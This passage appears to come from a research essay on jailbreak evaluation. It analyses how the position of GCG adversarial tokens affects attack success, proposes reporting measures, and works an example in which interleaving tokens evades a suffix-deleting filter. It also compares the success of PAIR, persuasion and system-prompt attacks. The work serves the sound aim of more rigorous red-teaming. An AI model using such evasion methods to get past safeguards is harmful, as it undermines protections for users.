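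Union coverage has a different weakness: it can only stay the same or grow as a tester adds settings. The PAIR researchers take the 19-point gain as evidence that different templates suit different requests. Random overlap would produce an even larger gain. If each template's successes fell on requests at random, the expected union for three rounds would be

1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31) = 93%

The observed figure is 88%. For one round, random overlap predicts 49%, and the observed figure is 48%. Repeating the best template three times might have worked just as well, since three attempts with a 69% success rate can cover from 69% to 97% of requests, depending on how much the requests vary in difficulty. The paper reports no repeated runs.

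Repeating a request can raise the measured success rate considerably, even when no setting changes. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8. A judge following StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one success for half of the requests, whereas it had found none with a single reply to each.

### Applying the measures to position

Position is also a setting, so both measures can be applied to the three-position GCG test in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. The last three columns below contain new calculations that neither paper reports.

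| Film-review classifier | Suffix | Infix | Prefix | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 58% | 26% | 60.3% | 0.38 | 97–100% |
| With the defence | 26% | 34% | 24% | 28.0% | 0.18 | 34–84% |

Variant sensitivity falls by half because the defence brings the three rates closer together. The suffix gave the highest rate without the defence, but with it the suffix rate is 8 points below the highest, so a suffix test alone may not be enough even if position now matters less. The 8-point gap is small enough to be chance, but variant sensitivity would not show it even if it were real.

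The chat models that Eddoubi and colleagues tested show this more clearly. On Qwen, prefixes succeeded on 60% of requests and suffixes on 45%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.125. On Mistral, the rates were 71% and 94%, which gives 0.12. The two sensitivities are almost the same, but a suffix-only test finds the higher rate on Mistral and falls 15 points short of it on Qwen. The gap between the suffix rate and the highest rate is a simpler and more useful measure here.

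Variant sensitivity is also unstable for models that resist most attacks. It is 0.75 if the attack success rates at four positions are 2%, 0%, 0% and 0%, but undefined if all four are 0%.

Union coverage is the share of inputs that an attacker who can try every position would break. For the defended classifier, the three published rates are consistent with any value from 34% to 84%.

The researchers could settle this by publishing 300 yes-or-no results, one for each review at each position. Readers could also use them to run a paired comparison of any two positions. The results would not reveal any adversarial tokens, so a laboratory that keeps its attack strings private could still publish them.

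### A reporting table

A benchmark that varies position should report ten things. The last column gives the reason for each.

| Item | What to report | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which text the attacker can write, and their access to the model | Whether a real attacker could use the tested positions |
| Positions | The slots for each placement and the rule for choosing them | Whether another laboratory is repeating the same test |
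| Optimised and test position | Both, for every score | Whether a low score comes from a full search or from moving a finished string |
| ASR by position | Each rate with its interval, plus results by request | Whether the differences exceed the noise, and how far the successes overlap |
| Worst position | The highest rate and its gap from the suffix rate | How much a suffix-only test would miss |
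| Union coverage | The union beside an equal number of searches at one position | Whether the gain comes from changing position or from trying again |
| Seeds | The number of searches per request and the spread of scores | Whether one lucky run explains the result |
| Compute | Steps, candidates per step, running time and replies judged | Whether one position had a more thorough search |
| Judge checks | How often people agree with the judge at each position | Whether the judge favours one position |
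| Defence's assumption | Where the defence expects the tokens, and scores without it | Whether the test includes attacks that the defence does not expect |

The usual threat-model labels are too broad for the first row, because attackers with the same black-box access may control different parts of the prompt.

Slot numbers make the next two rows easy to record. In "A Share the B soup recipe C", the test slots are 0, 2 and 4. If a tester finds a suffix for the soup request and then moves it to the front, the optimised slot is 4 and the test slot is 0. JailbreakBench could store both numbers by adding two fields to its existing record for each prompt.

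The compute row matters because "GCG" can mean searches of different sizes. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, and Nguyen and colleagues for 250. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same compute budget or the same success rate, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect a longer search.

Judges can be biased towards an attack because of the kind of reply it produces. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million replies and found gaps of up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a judge that looks for refusal phrases and 2.7% under one that follows StrongREJECT's criteria. They reviewed 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into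 English. Attack tokens placed inside a request could cause a similar error if the model responds to a garbled version of the request.

The last row may need more than the name of a defence. Where Chao and colleagues list erase-and-check as a baseline defence, they give its limit of 20 deleted tokens but do not say which of its three modes they used, so a reader cannot tell which positions its guarantee covers.

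### The table filled in

Suppose a laboratory tests a chat model with a filter that deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of a message and checks what remains. It uses 100 requests and 20 adversarial tokens. At each placement, it runs four searches per request with the filter and one without it.

| Placement | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter (95% interval) | Accepted replies that people confirmed |
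|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 52% | 6% (3–10%) | 22 of 24 |
| Prefix | 35% | 30% (22–38%) | 46 of 50 |
| Middle | 40% | 33% (25–41%) | 44 of 50 |
| Interleaved | 55% | 47% (38–56%) | 40 of 50 |

The other entries are as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the model's weights but can write only the user's message |
| Positions | First slot, slot nearest the middle, last slot, and an even spread over all slots |
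| Optimised and test position | The same for every score |
| Worst position | Interleaved, at 47%, which is 41 points above the suffix |
| Union coverage with the filter | 60% for one search at each placement, 9% for four suffix searches, 58% for four interleaved searches |
| Seeds | Four with the filter, one without |
| Compute | 2,000 searches of 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step and one judged reply per search |
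| Judge checks | The confirmed replies above, plus 50 rejected replies per placement, of which 3 of 200 were real successes |
| Defence's assumption | The adversarial tokens come last |

A suffix-only test would show that the filter cuts the success rate from 52% to 6%, but the highest rate across all four placements falls only from 55% to 47%. The filter works as designed, but an attacker can avoid most of its effect by spreading the tokens out.

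Four searches at different placements have a union coverage of 60% of requests, compared with 9% for four suffix searches, so extra attempts explain little of the gain. Four searches at the best placement, interleaved, break 58%, so combining placements adds almost nothing. If the laboratory had published only the first two figures, readers might have thought that the attacker needed all four placements.

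The judge checks reduce the interleaved attack's lead from 14 points to 9. Multiplying each rate by the share of accepted replies that people confirmed gives 38% for interleaved tokens and 29% for the middle block. The same correction would not work for the union, because a false success changes the union only if no other search broke that request. People would need to check the replies that added requests to the union.

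This test would take a lot of computing time. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG took 20 minutes per request for a seven-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 2,000 searches would take about 670 hours, and searches that start near the front would take longer. A smaller laboratory could use the staged test and report the same items, with wider intervals.

### Whether other attacks should come first

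An evaluator might reasonably object that this money would be better spent on other attacks. In JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama 2, while an attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search for tokens succeeded on 90%. On GPT-4, the rates were 4% and 78%. Changing the position of a GCG string is unlikely to close gaps that large.

Persuasive prompts in ordinary language can also beat GCG. Across the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a judge that followed StrongREJECT's criteria found that persuasion succeeded on 53% of requests and GCG on 27%. The comparison was uneven because the persuasion attack could use the best of five replies, while GCG had only one. A different judge scored GCG higher, at 21% compared with 7% for persuasion.

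An ordinary change to the system prompt can greatly change how often a fixed attack succeeds. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, reused finished attack prompts on models with five different system prompts, each describing a different personality. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time with the default system prompt and 58% of the time with one of the others.

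Park and colleagues also report that at least one of the five personalities beat the default in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance alone would produce a similar count, because if all six conditions were equally good, at least one of the other five would still beat the default about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of 21 combinations. But chance cannot explain a rise of 56 points. This kind of test also needs only one more reply per request for each system prompt.

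It is hard to say exactly how much more compute GCG takes than PAIR. Chao and colleagues count 256,000 queries per request for GCG and an average of 34 for PAIR on Vicuna. Beyer and colleagues count runs of the model, and estimate 256,000 for GCG and about 60,000 for a full PAIR attack. PAIR needs that many because its models write whole replies one token at a time. Each GCG run processes more tokens, so the real gap is probably larger than four to one, but it is far smaller than 256,000 to 34.

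The objection is mostly right for closed chatbots, where transferred GCG strings have rarely worked on newer models in any position. It is weaker for open models, because anyone with the weights can run a search. Position is also a setting within several kinds of attack, not a separate kind competing for the budget, as the objection implies. The attack that scored 90% on Llama 2 also uses a suffix, and Chao and colleagues do not report testing it with the tokens elsewhere.

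The best order therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to show.

| Purpose | Test first | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| Check a closed chatbot | Readable attacks and several ordinary system prompts | Other positions for any token string that works |
| Release an open model | Readable attacks and GCG suffixes | New searches at other positions on a small sample |
| Show that a defence stops GCG | GCG at a position the defence does not expect | The remaining positions and other attacks |

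In the third case, position comes first because the claim depends on it. Even if a filter designed for suffixes stopped persuasive prompts, that would not show that it stops GCG strings elsewhere in the prompt.

### Reading a suffix-only score

A published suffix score is a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who can choose any position under the same conditions. No standard correction can convert it into the highest rate, because the gain from changing position differs between models. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, interleaving raised GCG's success rate by 28 points on Llama-2-7B but did not raise it on Mistral.

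The success rate for suffixes limits how much a test of that position alone can underestimate a model's vulnerability. If suffixes succeed on 94% of requests, other positions can add at most 6 percentage points, and the reader already knows that the model is vulnerable. If suffixes succeed on 5%, other positions could add up to 95. Benchmarks therefore need to test a second position when the score is low, which is also when developers are most likely to cite it as evidence of safety.

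Published success rates for GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 3% in JailbreakBench to 31.8% in HarmBench and 56% in the original GCG paper. Chao and colleagues attribute the low JailbreakBench rate mainly to harder requests and a more cautious judge. These differences are larger than most position effects, so comparing a suffix score from one paper with a prefix score from another is unreliable.

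A benchmark should also report whether the model's training or defences involved suffixes. HarmBench includes a defence called R2D2, which trains a model on a pool of 180 GCG attacks and keeps updating them as the model changes. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both the training and test attacks used GCG, which HarmBench runs as a suffix attack.

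Evidence is mixed on whether R2D2 would resist attacks placed before the request. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers with a version of its training method and found no reliable protection against prefixes. But Beyer and colleagues say that R2D2 resists the genetic AutoDAN attack relatively well, which puts its text before the request. AutoDAN's text is readable, though, so a model might resist it and still be vulnerable to a GCG prefix.

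HarmBench's attack strings are public, so a tester could move the suffixes to the front of the requests and have the R2D2 model generate one reply to each. If the attacks succeeded on more than the published 5.9% of requests, that figure would be too low for an attacker who can choose the position. Otherwise, the tester would still need to search for new strings optimized for the front.
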